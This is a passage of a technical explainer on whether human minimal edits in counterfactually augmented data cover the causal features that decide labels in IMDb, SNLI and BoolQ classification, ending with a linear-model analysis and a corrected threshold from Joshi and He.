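# How Much of What Decides a Label Do Human Minimal Edits Cover?

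## Minimal edits, causal features and shortcuts

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. It learns from training examples, which are already correctly labeled, by picking up whatever in them predicts the label. This includes features a human reader would use, but also features that happen to accompany the label in one collection of texts, and a classifier that depends on those does badly on texts from elsewhere. Since 2019, researchers have tried to reduce this dependence by having people rewrite training examples just enough to change the correct label, then training on the originals and the rewrites together. The combined data is called counterfactually augmented data (CAD). Results have been mixed, and one explanation is that the people rewriting the examples change only a few of the things that decide the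 label. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and use models far smaller than today's.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, trained linear classifiers on IMDb film reviews and looked at which words carried the most weight. "Horror" was among the strongest signs of a negative review and "romantic" among the signs of a positive one, though neither word is a judgement of a film's quality. Such words are shortcuts, often called "spurious features", which predict the label in the training data but may not predict it elsewhere. "Excellent" and "awful" are causal features, or "robust features" in some papers, because their relation to the label holds from one source of data to the next. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented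 Data* that most consumer products have no film genre, but "awful" is a negative sign in a review of any product.

There are two ways to distinguish causal features from spurious ones. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton use intervention, calling a factor spurious if changing it would not change the label. For example, replacing "horror" with "romance" in a negative review leaves the review negative. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use stability across data sources. "Causal feature" has that second sense here, though the two definitions agree on the examples below.

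The other task is natural language inference (NLI). The classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). The standard dataset, SNLI, comes from *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). The researchers showed online workers the caption of a photo and asked for three new captions, one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the sample false caption described the pets sitting on a couch.

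Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier on SNLI hypotheses without their premises. It labelled 67% of the test set correctly, even though the task should be impossible without the premise. Always guessing the most common label gets 34%. Words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" were associated with the contradiction label, probably because negating a caption is a quick way to write a false one. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, repeated the check with a small neural model and got 61.6%. He counted 1,784 uses of "nobody is" in the training data, all in examples labelled contradiction.

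A correlation in the data does not prove that a given model uses it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of "never", which is associated with contradiction (odds ratio 2.86) in MultiNLI, a later relative of SNLI that draws on more genres of text. To test whether a model depends on such a word, *UNMASK* uses a language model to rewrite examples so that the suspected shortcut disappears but the correct label stays the same, then measures whether the classifier's prediction changes. The test confirmed nine of ten candidate shortcuts for BERT and six for RoBERTa, two language models that appear in much of the CAD literature. It confirmed none for sentiment.

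### The editing procedure

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton gave workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk documents with their labels and asked them to revise the text. The workers had to make the opposite label apply (or, in NLI, a specified other label), keep the text coherent, and make no unnecessary changes. One worker turned a negative passage about a sports film into a positive one by changing "worst" to "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. For NLI, workers revised only the hypothesis or only the premise, once for each of the two labels the pair did not already have.

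A change that meets these conditions is a minimal edit, and the text it starts from is the seed example. CAD consists of the seeds and their edited versions. Newer papers still define their methods by contrast with this approach. For example, *CoBA* (2025), which targets a wider range of shortcuts, contrasts its approach with earlier augmentation that makes minimal changes while flipping the label.

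Minimal editing removes shortcuts mainly because editors may not make unnecessary changes. Someone turning a negative horror review into a positive one has no reason to change the word "horror", so it now occurs once under each label. Across the whole dataset, its presence no longer predicts the label. The same happens to "script", "will" and every other word that editors leave in place. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to list the shortcuts beforehand. Román Jaimes gives a particularly clear example. He has a language model edit only the premise, so that each hypothesis appears twice with two different labels. In the validation set he built this way, phrases that had nearly always appeared with one label appeared with it exactly half the time.

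Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues offer two causal readings of the edit. In the first, the text causes the label, as when an annotator reads a review and marks it, and the editor changes the part of the text that determines the label. In the second, the label causes the text, because a reviewer's opinion shapes the review, and the editor supplies the review that the same person would have written with the opposite opinion. Either way, the edit cuts the link between the label and everything that is merely correlated with it. They call the analysis speculative and concede a gap between their simple model and real text. The model has only one causal feature, so it cannot represent an editor who changes one causal feature and leaves another alone.

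Early results for sentiment were encouraging. A support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) trained on 1,707 original reviews scored 80.0% on original test reviews but 51.0%, about chance, on edited ones. Trained on originals and edits together, it scored 83.7% on the original test reviews and 87.3% on the edited ones. It also did better out of domain (on data for the same task from a different source), scoring 87.6% on Yelp reviews, against 81.8% for the same classifier trained on an equal number of unedited reviews. For NLI, however, Huang, Liu and Bowman found in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) that adding edited pairs helped no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones.

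### The pizza example

Joshi and He explain the disappointment with one pair of sentences. The premise is "The lady is standing next to her two children who are eating a pizza." The seed hypothesis, "The two children near the lady are eating something", follows from it. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking", and the label becomes contradiction. (SNLI's convention is that both sentences describe one scene, and readers take the premise to mention everything important in it, though in strict logic the children could be doing both.) The editor could just as well have changed "two" to "three", with the same result.

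Joshi and He use a Naive Bayes classifier, which weighs each word by how much more often it occurs under one label than under another. If it is trained on only the seed and the "drinking" version, "two", "children", "near" and "lady" get zero weight because they occur equally often under both labels. Only "eating" and "drinking" affect the prediction. Given the hypothesis that three children are eating something, the classifier predicts entailment, because "eating" occurred under that label and it has no information about "three".

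Pairing cancels whatever stays constant between the two versions. This is useful for "horror", which is irrelevant to the verdict, but it also cancels "two", which the editor left unchanged only because another edit had already flipped the label. Nothing in the data distinguishes these cases. The editor followed the instructions, since changing both the verb and the number would have broken the rule against unnecessary changes. That rule removes shortcuts, but it also leaves causal features unedited.

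A two-sentence training set is an extreme case. Ordinary SNLI contains hypotheses that get the number wrong, and a model trained on it may learn to check numbers, as Joshi and He note. Models like BERT have also learned a good deal about language from earlier training. How much of the effect remains in real models and datasets has to be measured.

### Two ways to fail

Discussions of CAD often conflate two outcomes that can occur separately. One is neglect, in which a causal feature that the editors left unchanged loses weight or never gains any. The classifier in the pizza example fails this way. It has learned something true about verbs but ignores numbers. It has not learned a shortcut, at least if it compares the verb in the hypothesis with the verb in the premise.

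If the model has only learned that "drinking" means contradiction, it has learned a shortcut that the edit created. This is the other outcome, in which the model relies on shortcuts as much as before or more. Editors have habits, as did the people who wrote the original hypotheses. If many editors turn entailments into contradictions by inserting "not", negation will predict contradiction even more strongly in the augmented data than in the seeds. Joshi and He trace the difficulty to the fact that a causal feature in text appears only as particular words. In the pizza pair, the label depends on whether the two sentences agree about what the children are doing, but the editor can change that only by changing the words, and any new word becomes a possible cue. Editing the premise while keeping the hypothesis fixed blocks cues in the hypothesis, but not those in the new premises.

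A fall in out-of-domain accuracy doesn't show whether a model neglects unedited causal features or relies on a shortcut, because either could cause it. Testing for neglect requires examples in which an unedited causal feature decides the label, and testing for shortcut reliance requires examples in which the shortcut points to the wrong answer, such as a true hypothesis containing "not".

### Coverage and edit diversity

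Coverage is the share of the causal features that the edits change. In NLI, it is often low within a single example. The pizza hypothesis claims that there are two people, that they are children, that they are near the lady and that they are eating, and falsifying any one of these claims is enough for a contradiction. Coverage is probably higher for sentiment, since a review with five complaints may need most of them rewritten before a reader would call it positive.

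Low coverage within each example need not matter if different editors change different things. Edit diversity is the number of different causal features, or kinds of edit, represented across a dataset's edits. A thousand pairs that each alter one claim could together cover every kind of claim. If every pair instead altered the verb and the number, coverage per example would be higher, but a model would learn nothing from the edits about places or people.

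The proportion of each kind of edit also matters. Suppose Naive Bayes is trained, with the usual smoothing (adding one to every count), on ten pairs built on the pizza sentence, nine changing "eating" to "drinking" and one changing "two" to "three". "Eating" then favours entailment by 11 to 2, and "three" favours contradiction by only 2 to 1, so the model still labels the hypothesis with three children eating as entailment. It takes three number edits in ten to reverse the answer. Neural networks do not add up words in this way, but the arithmetic shows how a dataset can include a kind of edit too rarely to change the prediction.

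Coverage is hard to measure directly because nobody has a complete list of the causal features in real text. Researchers mostly use edit types instead, which are classes of edits defined by linguistic form, such as negation, quantifier, insertion or word replacement. Joshi and He train on one edit type at a time and compare accuracy on test sets made with the same type (aligned) and with other types (unaligned). Edit type is a rough proxy for causal features, since edits of the same type can alter quite different claims. For example, changing "eating" to "drinking" and changing "lady" to "man" are both word replacements.

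### The three datasets

Most of the evidence comes from three human-edited datasets, two of them made by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton. Their IMDb set contains 2,440 film reviews, each with one edited version. Their SNLI set starts from 2,500 sentence pairs and contains the 9,064 edited pairs that remained after other workers checked them, up to four for each original pair.

The third builds on *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019), a collection of 16,000 yes/no questions that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, had workers expand about 4,000 of these questions into about 17,000. The workers could add or remove up to four terms, and they kept revising until a RoBERTa model had low confidence in the right answer, a rule meant to elicit more interesting questions. They tried to flip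 the answer but did not always succeed, so some of the questions are not minimal edits in the strict sense. The set does include several edits of the same seed question. For example, a question about whether there will be a season 4 of the television series *Da Vinci's Demons* led to one about season 3 and another about whether there will be no season 4. Between them, these edits changed the number, the tense and the negation.

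## What human editors changed and what they left alone

Kaushik and colleagues, who made the IMDb and SNLI sets, asked workers to make few changes but did not ask them to vary their edits. Within those limits, workers could flip a label however they liked. The final data includes edits from 518 workers, and their choices are visible in the edited texts without training a classifier.

### Edits to film reviews

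Kaushik and colleagues describe eight common patterns in the edited reviews.

| Pattern | Original | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Recasting fact as hoped for | "is fantastic" | "is supposed to be fantastic" |
| Suggesting sarcasm | a deep and realistic view | the same words in scare quotes, plus "who are they kidding?" |
| Inserting modifiers | Atlantis' landscape | Atlantis' predictable landscape |
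| Replacing modifiers | "highly fascinating" | "highly expected" |
| Inserting phrases | "hardly any action" | the same, plus "or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes" |
| Diminishing via qualifiers | "more and more intriguing" | "only slightly more intriguing" |
| Differing perspectives | "not all of the story makes full sense" | "some of the story makes sense" |
| Changing ratings | 3 stars out of 10 | 8 stars out of 10 |

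The patterns are reported without counts, so they show that editors did all of these things but not how often. They also show that editors can reverse an opinion while leaving its wording in place. An editor who writes that the world of Atlantis "is supposed to be fantastic" has changed the verdict, but the word "fantastic" now appears in a negative review. A classifier that weighs single words would learn from this pair that "fantastic" is uninformative and that "supposed" indicates a negative review. So a causal feature can lose weight even when the editor changed it.

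Kaushik and colleagues also list the ten words that editors most often removed and the ten they most often inserted. Editors turning negative reviews positive removed "bad", "worst" and "waste", and inserted "great", "good", "best" and "amazing". The lists for turning positive reviews negative are less informative. Seven words, including "movie", "film" and "story", appear on both lists, and "bad" is the only inserted word that plainly expresses a judgement. These are raw counts, which favour words that are common everywhere.

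*CORE* (2022), which is mainly about retrieval-assisted editing, uses a more informative statistic, a z-score for how far a word's split between the labels departs from chance. In 1,700 original reviews combined with 1,700 human edits, the words most strongly tied to the negative label were "bad", "worst", "terrible" and "boring", all with scores between 15 and 17. Most of these could appear in a bad review of anything, so the data covers general words of disapproval well. Word counts miss specific complaints, such as that the story makes no sense, because reviewers phrase them in too many different ways.

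### Two editors of the same review

Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers. To compare the workers' edits, they marked the positions in the original where each had replaced or inserted something, and computed the Jaccard similarity of the two sets. This is the number of positions both workers changed, divided by the number at least one changed. Suppose a review calls the plot dull, the acting wooden, the music loud and the ending slow. If one worker changes "dull", "wooden" and "slow", and the other changes "dull" and "loud", they share one of the four changed positions, so the similarity is 25%.

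The real average was 25.5%. It was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and fell steadily with length, to 16.2% for the longest reviews (301 to 329 tokens).

If two editors change the same number of positions, a similarity of 25.5% means that each shares about 41% of their positions with the other. The typical editor therefore left alone more than half of the places that a colleague had changed, and in nearly all cases still reversed the review. (Kaushik and colleagues read every revision and rejected about 2%, because the sentiment was unchanged or the text was spam.)

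The agreement is still well above chance. *CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023), a paper on generating such edits automatically, reports a normalised edit distance of 0.14 between the human-edited reviews and their originals, so editors changed roughly one token in seven. Two people who each picked 14% of the positions at random would have a similarity of about 7.5%.

Overlap in edited positions only roughly measures overlap in causal features, and it probably understates how much editors agree. For example, one editor may delete "not" from "not good" while another changes "good" to "bad". Both edits address the same complaint, but they share no position.

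Kaushik and colleagues kept one of each pair of revisions at random. This kept the design simple, with one edited version per review, but it discarded a second set of choices about the same text that they had already paid for. In the example above, the second editor left "wooden" alone. If only that version is kept, "wooden" occurs once under each label, and a word-counting classifier learns nothing from it. If both versions are kept, the word occurs in the one negative text but in only one of the two positive texts, so it keeps some weight. Assuming both editors changed the same number of positions, keeping both versions would have raised the number of different positions edited per review by about 60%, and by about 70% for the longest reviews.

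### Edits to sentence pairs

In the edited SNLI hypotheses, Kaushik and colleagues found seven patterns:

- changing or removing an action (dropping "while camping" from a sentence about a woman washing dishes)
- substituting an entity
- adding a detail to an entity (glasses become bifocals)
- inserting a relationship ("another woman" becomes "a family member")
- changing a number
- adding or removing a negation
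- writing something unrelated to the premise

Edits to the premise mostly changed the evidence for a fixed hypothesis. Workers added direct or indirect evidence, removed or replaced evidence, made a term more abstract ("woman" to "person"), changed a number, or swapped an entity. When the hypothesis was that a man was walking to meet a friend, one worker changed the premise so that he was walking away from his friend.

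The word lists add little information about which claims editors changed. "Wearing", "white", "blue", "black" and "man" are among the ten words most often removed from hypotheses for all six combinations of old and new label, which reflects what photo captions are about. The inserted words vary slightly more. "No" is among the ten most inserted only when the target was contradiction, and "old" only when it was neutral. Both are unsurprising, since negation was already associated with contradiction in the original SNLI and captions seldom show how old anyone is, but they suggest that many editors made the same kinds of edits.

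### How the BoolQ edits came about

Khashabi and colleagues kept the Wikipedia paragraph fixed and had workers change only the question. In pilot runs, workers used different strategies for questions answered "yes" and those answered "no". The researchers therefore split the editing into two phases, one for each answer, so that workers could concentrate on one kind of change at a time.

Other workers then answered the new questions from the paragraph, with "cannot be inferred from the paragraph" as a third option. The researchers dropped any question that had no clear majority answer or that could not be answered from the paragraph. They also checked each question in isolation, because some edited questions make sense only beside the question they came from. The remaining questions form groups around their seeds, with a median of three questions per group and an average of 4.3.

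A group of edits to the same question can change several of its causal features, whereas the IMDb set has only one revision per review. To get diverse edits, Khashabi and colleagues proposed showing workers thought-provoking suggestions and recruiting a varied pool of people. They also had workers keep editing until a RoBERTa model had low confidence, which discourages the easiest changes. However, this rule favors changes that RoBERTa found hard, which are not necessarily the ones missing from the data.

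### Counting edits by type

Joshi and He sorted the edits in the SNLI and BoolQ training sets by linguistic form. The percentages below are shares of all the examples they sorted.

| Edit type | Definition | SNLI | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase replacement | Replaces a short phrase, leaving the rest of the parse tree intact | 2,760 (40.0%) | 1,866 (35.3%) |
| Word replacement | Replaces a few words with others of the same part of speech | 1,568 (22.7%) | 1,737 (32.9%) |
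| Insertion | Only adds words or short phrases | 1,462 (21.2%) | 536 (10.2%) |
| Deletion | Only removes words or short phrases | 562 (8.1%) | 44 (0.8%) |
| Quantifier | Changes a number word | 344 (5.0%) | 414 (7.8%) |
| Negation | Changes a negation | 200 (2.9%) | 683 (12.9%) |

The counts include seed examples as well as edits, so the number of edits is roughly half as large. For SNLI, that leaves about 100 negations, 170 changes of number, and 3,450 edits in total. The SNLI training set has 6,664 edits, so the table covers only about half of them. The rest presumably mix several kinds of change or fit none of the rules.

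Replacements make up well over half of both sets. Changes of number are rare, but that is not necessarily a fault. If the number decides the label in one natural example out of twenty, a 5% share is about right. The counts can't show whether the share is right, because they don't measure how often each feature matters outside the edited data.

A bigger difficulty is that edit types correspond only loosely to causal features. Word replacement covers verbs, colours and entities, so a model could be given a thousand such edits, none of which changes a colour. Different edit types can also alter the same feature. One SNLI premise describes a man with glasses, and the seed hypothesis says he has none. Removing the negation makes the hypothesis true, and so would replacing "no glasses" with "spectacles", which is a change of phrase. Sometimes the edited word is not the feature that decides the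 label. One editor changed "grill" to "chair" in a caption of a young man laughing, and the hypothesis that he is outside went from entailed to neutral. The edit looks like a change of object, but the label changed because the grill had implied that he was outside.

Kaushik and colleagues' patterns are closer to causal features, since they refer to actions, relationships and numbers, but the researchers don't report how often each pattern occurs. Joshi and He report frequencies, but for categories that don't correspond one-to-one with the causal features. Neither paper gives coverage, and someone would have to reread the edits to combine the two sets of findings.

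The table also barely covers changes to sentence structure. Its rules come from Polyjuice, a program that generates counterfactual text. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight Polyjuice types, and Joshi and He use all but restructuring and shuffling. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* that minimal editing leads people to change words and ignore structure. They infer this from the mistakes of trained models, not from counts of edits. Their claim is plausible because restructuring a sentence is seldom the smallest way to reverse its label, but the sarcastic asides in the film reviews show that some editors did more than swap words.

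### Why the task matters

An editor can make an entailed hypothesis with four claims, like the pizza sentence, no longer entailed by changing just one, for a coverage of 25%. Making a hypothesis entailed can take more work, because the editor must fix every false claim. The SNLI sample caption that put two running dogs on a couch is wrong about both the action and the place, so both need to change.

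This logic also explains some of the differences in Joshi and He's counts. Deletion is useful in NLI, where removing an unsupported detail can turn a neutral hypothesis into an entailed one. Removing a detail from a yes/no question seldom reverses the answer, and deletions make up under 1% of the BoolQ edits. Negating the question does reverse the answer, which is probably why negation is more than four times as common in BoolQ as in SNLI.

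Reviews work more like a tally. Suppose readers judge a review by whether it has more praise or more complaints. If it has five complaints and no praise, an editor must turn at least three complaints into compliments, for a coverage of 60%. Keeping the review coherent takes more changes, since a rave with two unexplained complaints reads oddly. A mixed review with five complaints and three compliments needs only two complaints reversed.

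Fan and colleagues make a related argument. They suggest, as an intuition, that sentiment has relatively few causal features, so edits reach most of them, whereas NLI has many and edits miss more. Human edits change a larger share of the text in SNLI than in reviews, but they do not necessarily cover more of the causal features. Treviso and colleagues found a normalised distance of 0.42 for the human SNLI edits, three times the figure for reviews. The SNLI sentences average under eight tokens, so an edit changes about three of them, against about 26 in a 184-token review. Much of a review is plot, names and asides that have no bearing on the verdict, whereas nearly every content word in a short hypothesis belongs to some claim. Changing three words in a hypothesis may therefore change only one claim, as when an editor replaces "indoors" with "on the soccer field" in a sentence about a group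 of students.

The overlap between editors is better evidence, and it counts against the strong claim that reversing a review requires changing most of its opinions. If that were true, two editors would mostly have changed the same places, but in the longest reviews they shared fewer than one position in six. The measure is crude, but editors of long reviews probably left many opinions unchanged. Coverage is likely to be higher for sentiment than for NLI, as the logic of the tasks implies, but there is little reason to think it is close to complete.

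### Expert editors and the effect of instructions

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), researchers did the editing. A contrast set is a group of small variations on one test example that usually change the label, and it is used for testing models rather than training them. Gardner and colleagues recommend starting with a list of the phenomena a dataset is supposed to involve, then having experts edit test examples according to the list. They advise against using crowd workers because such lists are hard to convey to non-experts. Unlike Khashabi and colleagues, they also keep models out of the process so that the edits do not reflect one model's weaknesses.

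In their example from NLVR2, a task in which a model judges whether a sentence about two images is true, the original sentence describes two similarly coloured chow dogs in similar poses. One edit turns the dogs into cats, another changes the number of dogs to three, and a third makes their colours differ. Each edit is minimal, and together they change three causal features of the sentence.

The BoolQ contrast set has 339 questions in 70 groups, while the IMDb set has 488 examples in 488 groups, one edit per review. In the sample IMDb edit, the expert changed "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection" to "creates a deep connection" and a "promising" premise to a "perfect" one, but left "offbeat humour abounds" alone. Experts did not rewrite more than crowd workers. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) gives a token-level edit distance of 0.136 for expert IMDb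 edits, and Treviso and colleagues found 0.14 for the crowd's, though the two papers may not calculate it the same way.

Any advantage experts have must therefore come from what they change. This fits Khashabi and colleagues' description of the expert BoolQ questions as departing from the patterns common in crowdsourced edits. Gardner and colleagues, however, do not expect even experts to find every gap in a dataset, and they note that a contrast set can reveal a model's failure but cannot prove its success.

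It is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from expertise rather than the instructions, because the experts worked from a list of phenomena while the crowd workers were asked to make few changes. A list might have helped the crowd workers too, and it would have added little time. The experts took one to three minutes per example on most datasets, while Kaushik and colleagues' workers took about five minutes per review and four per sentence in pilot runs.

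*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tests the effect of asking for a minimal edit, although its editors are language models and its data are tables of numbers. Each model had to alter a record, such as the details of a house, so that its own prediction would change. Without a request for a minimal change, OpenAI's o3 always succeeded, but it overshot the point where the prediction flips by 16% to 50% of the data's full range, depending on the dataset. When the prompt did ask for a minimal change, Gemma 2 27B found the smallest possible one in 31.5% of the income records, up from none. DeepSeek-R1 32B's rate on the same records fell from 6.9% to 3.9%. People may respond quite differently, but the result is a reason to take the wording of the task seriously.

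### Measuring edit diversity

*A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) lists the number of edit types and self-BLEU among the ways to measure how varied edits are. The number of edit types has the problems described above, and it also ignores proportions, so one negation in a dataset counts as much as a thousand. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. Self-BLEU compares the texts in a collection with each other, and a lower score means greater diversity.

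Self-BLEU works poorly on minimal edits in particular. Treviso and colleagues scored eight sets of IMDb edits, one human and seven automatic. The human edits were the closest to their originals and had the worst diversity score, 82. The two sets furthest from their originals, with edit distances of about 0.65, had the best scores, 21 and 23. On these reviews, self-BLEU seems largely to measure how much text changed.

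*DISCO* (2022), which generates edits with GPT-3, reports much lower self-BLEU for them than for human edits. It acknowledges that self-BLEU captures only vocabulary and syntax, and also measures the statistical distance between the original and edited examples. GPT-3's edits are further from the originals than the human edits are, which *DISCO* takes as a sign of more diverse information. But the distance can also grow because the edits are longer or in a different style, even if they don't cover a wider range of causal features.

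The pizza hypothesis shows how much such scores can differ from coverage. Four edits, changing the number, the people, the place and the action respectively, would together change every claim in the sentence, but self-BLEU would rate them as nearly identical. Four captions of unrelated photos would score as far more diverse, even if editors changed only the verb in each.

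## What a linear model predicts when only some causal features are edited

Reading the edits shows what editors left unchanged, but not how a classifier then uses it. Joshi and He worked this out for a case simple enough to solve by hand, in which a text is a list of numbers and the classifier is a weighted sum. They call it a "toy theoretical example" in the abstract of the 2022 conference version of their paper. The example explains the mechanism well, but its best-known quantitative claim, about how much editing is enough, contains an algebra mistake.

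### The model and its symbols

The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example is a list of features *x*, and each feature is an average value that depends on the label, plus random noise. The features fall into three groups:

- *e*: the average values, in a positive example, of the causal features that the editor changes
- *u*: the average values of the causal features that the editor leaves unedited
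- *s*: the average values of the shortcuts

In a negative example, all these averages have the opposite sign. The noise is normally distributed with variance 1 and independent across features. In a film review, *e* might stand for remarks about the acting, *u* for remarks about the plot and *s* for signs of the genre, such as "romance".

The squared norm of a list of numbers is the sum of their squares, and here it measures how strongly a group of features indicates the label. In Joshi and He's main result, the causal features and the shortcuts each have a total squared norm of 1, so the two groups are equally informative in training. The edited share *m* is the squared norm of *e*, and the squared norm of *u* is 1 − *m*. If *m* is 0.25, the edits cover a quarter of the causal signal.

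In Joshi and He's model, the label generates the features, so a classifier trained on ordinary data will use the shortcut. An earlier linear analysis by Kaushik and colleagues shows how this depends on the causal direction. If the causal feature produces the label and the model can measure it perfectly, least squares gives the shortcut no weight, because the shortcut adds no information once the causal feature is known. If the causal feature is measured with error, weight moves to the shortcut, and the causal feature's weight approaches zero as the error grows without limit. If the label produces the features, the shortcut gets weight even without measurement error, because each feature is an imperfect sign of the label and a second one improves the prediction.

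### How the weights come out

The classifier's output is *w* · *x*, the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. Least squares chooses the weights *w* that minimize the average of (*y* − *w* · *x*)². The solution depends only on how each feature varies with the label and how the features vary with one another. It satisfies *Mw* = *b*, where *b* is the average of *x* times *y*, and *M* is the matrix of average products of every pair of features.

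For the seeds alone, *b* is the list of averages (*e*, *u*, *s*), which has a squared norm of 2. *M* is the identity matrix, which comes from the noise, plus the outer product of that list with itself. Multiplying (*e*, *u*, *s*) by *M* therefore gives 3(*e*, *u*, *s*), with one copy from the noise and two from the averages. The weights are then (*e*, *u*, *s*)/3, so the shortcut counts for as much as the causal features.

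The effect of an edit is easier to see if we record whether each group of features points towards the example's own label (+) or away from it (−).

| Example | Edited causal features | Unedited causal features | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | + | + | + |
| Complete edit | + | (none left) | − |
| Partial edit | + | − | − |

A complete edit changes every causal feature to suit the new label but leaves the shortcut unchanged, so the shortcut now points to the old label. With one edit per seed, the shortcut's agreement with the label and with the causal features averages to zero, so least squares gives it no weight. The remaining causal signal has squared norm 1, and the same multiplication gives weights of (*e*, *u*)/2. These are the ideal weights, which least squares would find if there were no shortcuts.

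With a partial edit, the unedited causal features also keep pointing to the old label. Their covariances with the label and with the edited features both cancel to zero, so least squares gives them zero weight. The edited features get *e*/(1 + *m*), which is somewhat more per unit of signal than under complete editing, because the model now predicts the label from them alone.

The last two columns have the same signs in every row. If *u* and *s* are equally strong, swapping them leaves the training data statistically unchanged, so no learning method could tell from these data which feature is causal and which is the shortcut. This applies to a neural network trained from scratch on the same numbers as well as to least squares. Knowing which edit belongs to which seed would not help, because both features stay constant within a pair.

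### When partial editing is worse than none

So partial editing removes the shortcut but also some causal features, and whether this helps overall depends on how much of each it removes. Joshi and He compare the trained classifier with the ideal one on test data in which the causal features behave as before but the shortcut is pure noise. They measure error as the average squared difference between the two classifiers' outputs.

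The seed-trained classifier has an error of 1/6. According to Proposition 1 in the preprint, partial editing gives a higher error whenever *m* is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767. By that figure, editors would have to cover more than three quarters of the causal signal before their edits reduced the error, which would count strongly against minimal editing.

The figure doesn't follow from the stated assumptions. The correction below is this reference's own calculation, so the steps are given in full. Squaring the difference between the ideal output and the partial-edit output leaves three terms:

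- the average square of the ideal output, which is 1/2
- the average square of the partial-edit output, which is *m*/(1 + *m*)
- minus twice the average product of the two outputs

The preprint's proof gives the last term as −*m*. It gets there by setting the covariance between edited and unedited causal features to zero in the test data. But both groups follow the label, so they vary together, and their covariance is the product of their means. (The first term of the same proof includes this covariance, so the proof is also inconsistent with itself.) Restoring it changes the last term to −2*m*/(1 + *m*), and the total becomes

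error = 1/2 − *m*/(1 + *m*).

This is larger than 1/6 only when *m* is below 1/2.

The threshold is lower because the edited features can partly stand in for the unedited ones. A review that praises the acting probably praises the plot too, so a classifier that uses only the remarks about acting still gets some of the information in the remarks about the plot. Treating the two as unrelated overstates the error from partial editing. At *m* = 0.6, the published formula gives an error of 0.275, well above 1/6, while the corrected one gives 0.125, below 1/6.

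The table compares the two formulas and also gives each classifier's accuracy on the same test data. For positive examples, accuracy is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the mean of the classifier's output divided by its standard deviation.

| Training data | Error, published formula | Error, corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.167 | 0.167 | 76.0% |
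| Partial edits, *m* = 0.25 | 0.450 | 0.300 | 69.1% |
| Partial edits, *m* = 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 76.0% |
| Partial edits, *m* = 0.6 | 0.275 | 0.125 | 78.1% |
| Partial edits, *m* = 0.75 | 0.179 | 0.071 | 80.7% |
| Complete edits | 0 | 0 | 84.1% |

The accuracies cross at the same place as the corrected errors, and the differences between them are modest at these settings. Compared with no editing, reaching only a quarter of the causal signal lowers accuracy by about seven points, and reaching three quarters raises it by nearly five.

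Joshi and He's qualitative conclusion still holds after the correction. Editing can stop a model from learning unedited causal features, and too little editing can do net harm. The abstracts of the preprint and the conference version both state this conclusion without the threshold.

### Fisher's discriminant and "myopia"

A second analysis also arrives at one half, but by a different method. In *Improving the Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) coined the term "myopia phenomenon" for a model's tendency to use only the causal features that editors changed. They make the argument in words in that short conference paper and derive it from Fisher's linear discriminant in the longer version. Fisher's method, from 1936, finds the weighted sum of features that best separates two classes relative to the spread within each class.

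Fan and colleagues make the same assumptions about the features as Joshi and He, except that the noise can differ from one feature to another. Each feature's weight is its average divided by its noise variance, so a feature with a large average gets less weight if it is noisy. Training on the seeds gives weight to all three groups of features, while training on partial edits gives weight only to the edited causal features. They then measure how close each set of weights is to the ideal set by the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

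With unit noise, their formulas reduce to

- seeds only: 1/√(1 + |*s*|²/(|*e*|² + |*u*|²))
- partial edits: 1/√(1 + |*u*|²/|*e*|²)

where the bars denote the norm. The first depends on how strong the shortcut is relative to all the causal features, and the second on how much causal signal the editors missed relative to what they reached. Fan and colleagues conclude that either classifier can be the better one, and they don't look for the crossing point. Putting in Joshi and He's norms gives 1/√2 for the seeds and √*m* for partial edits, which are equal at *m* = 1/2.

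This checks the algebra more than it provides independent evidence. With two equally common labels, least squares and Fisher's discriminant always choose the same direction, so the two papers in effect study the same classifier. But the cosine calculation doesn't use the term that is wrong in the proof of Proposition 1, and when the causal features have a norm of 1, the cosine equals the ratio that determines the accuracies in the table.

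The threshold of one half comes from making the shortcut as strong as all the causal features combined. In general, partial editing does better when *m* exceeds 1/(1 + |*s*|²). If the shortcut's squared norm is 2, the edits must reach more than a third of the causal signal, and if it is 0.5, more than two thirds. Minimal edits are therefore most useful when the seeds contain a strong shortcut, and they can do more harm on a clean dataset.

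### Shortcuts that still work, and shortcuts that reverse

All of this assumes the shortcut is useless at test time, but often it isn't. The word "horror" may predict bad reviews on another film site nearly as well as on IMDb, and elsewhere it may predict good ones.

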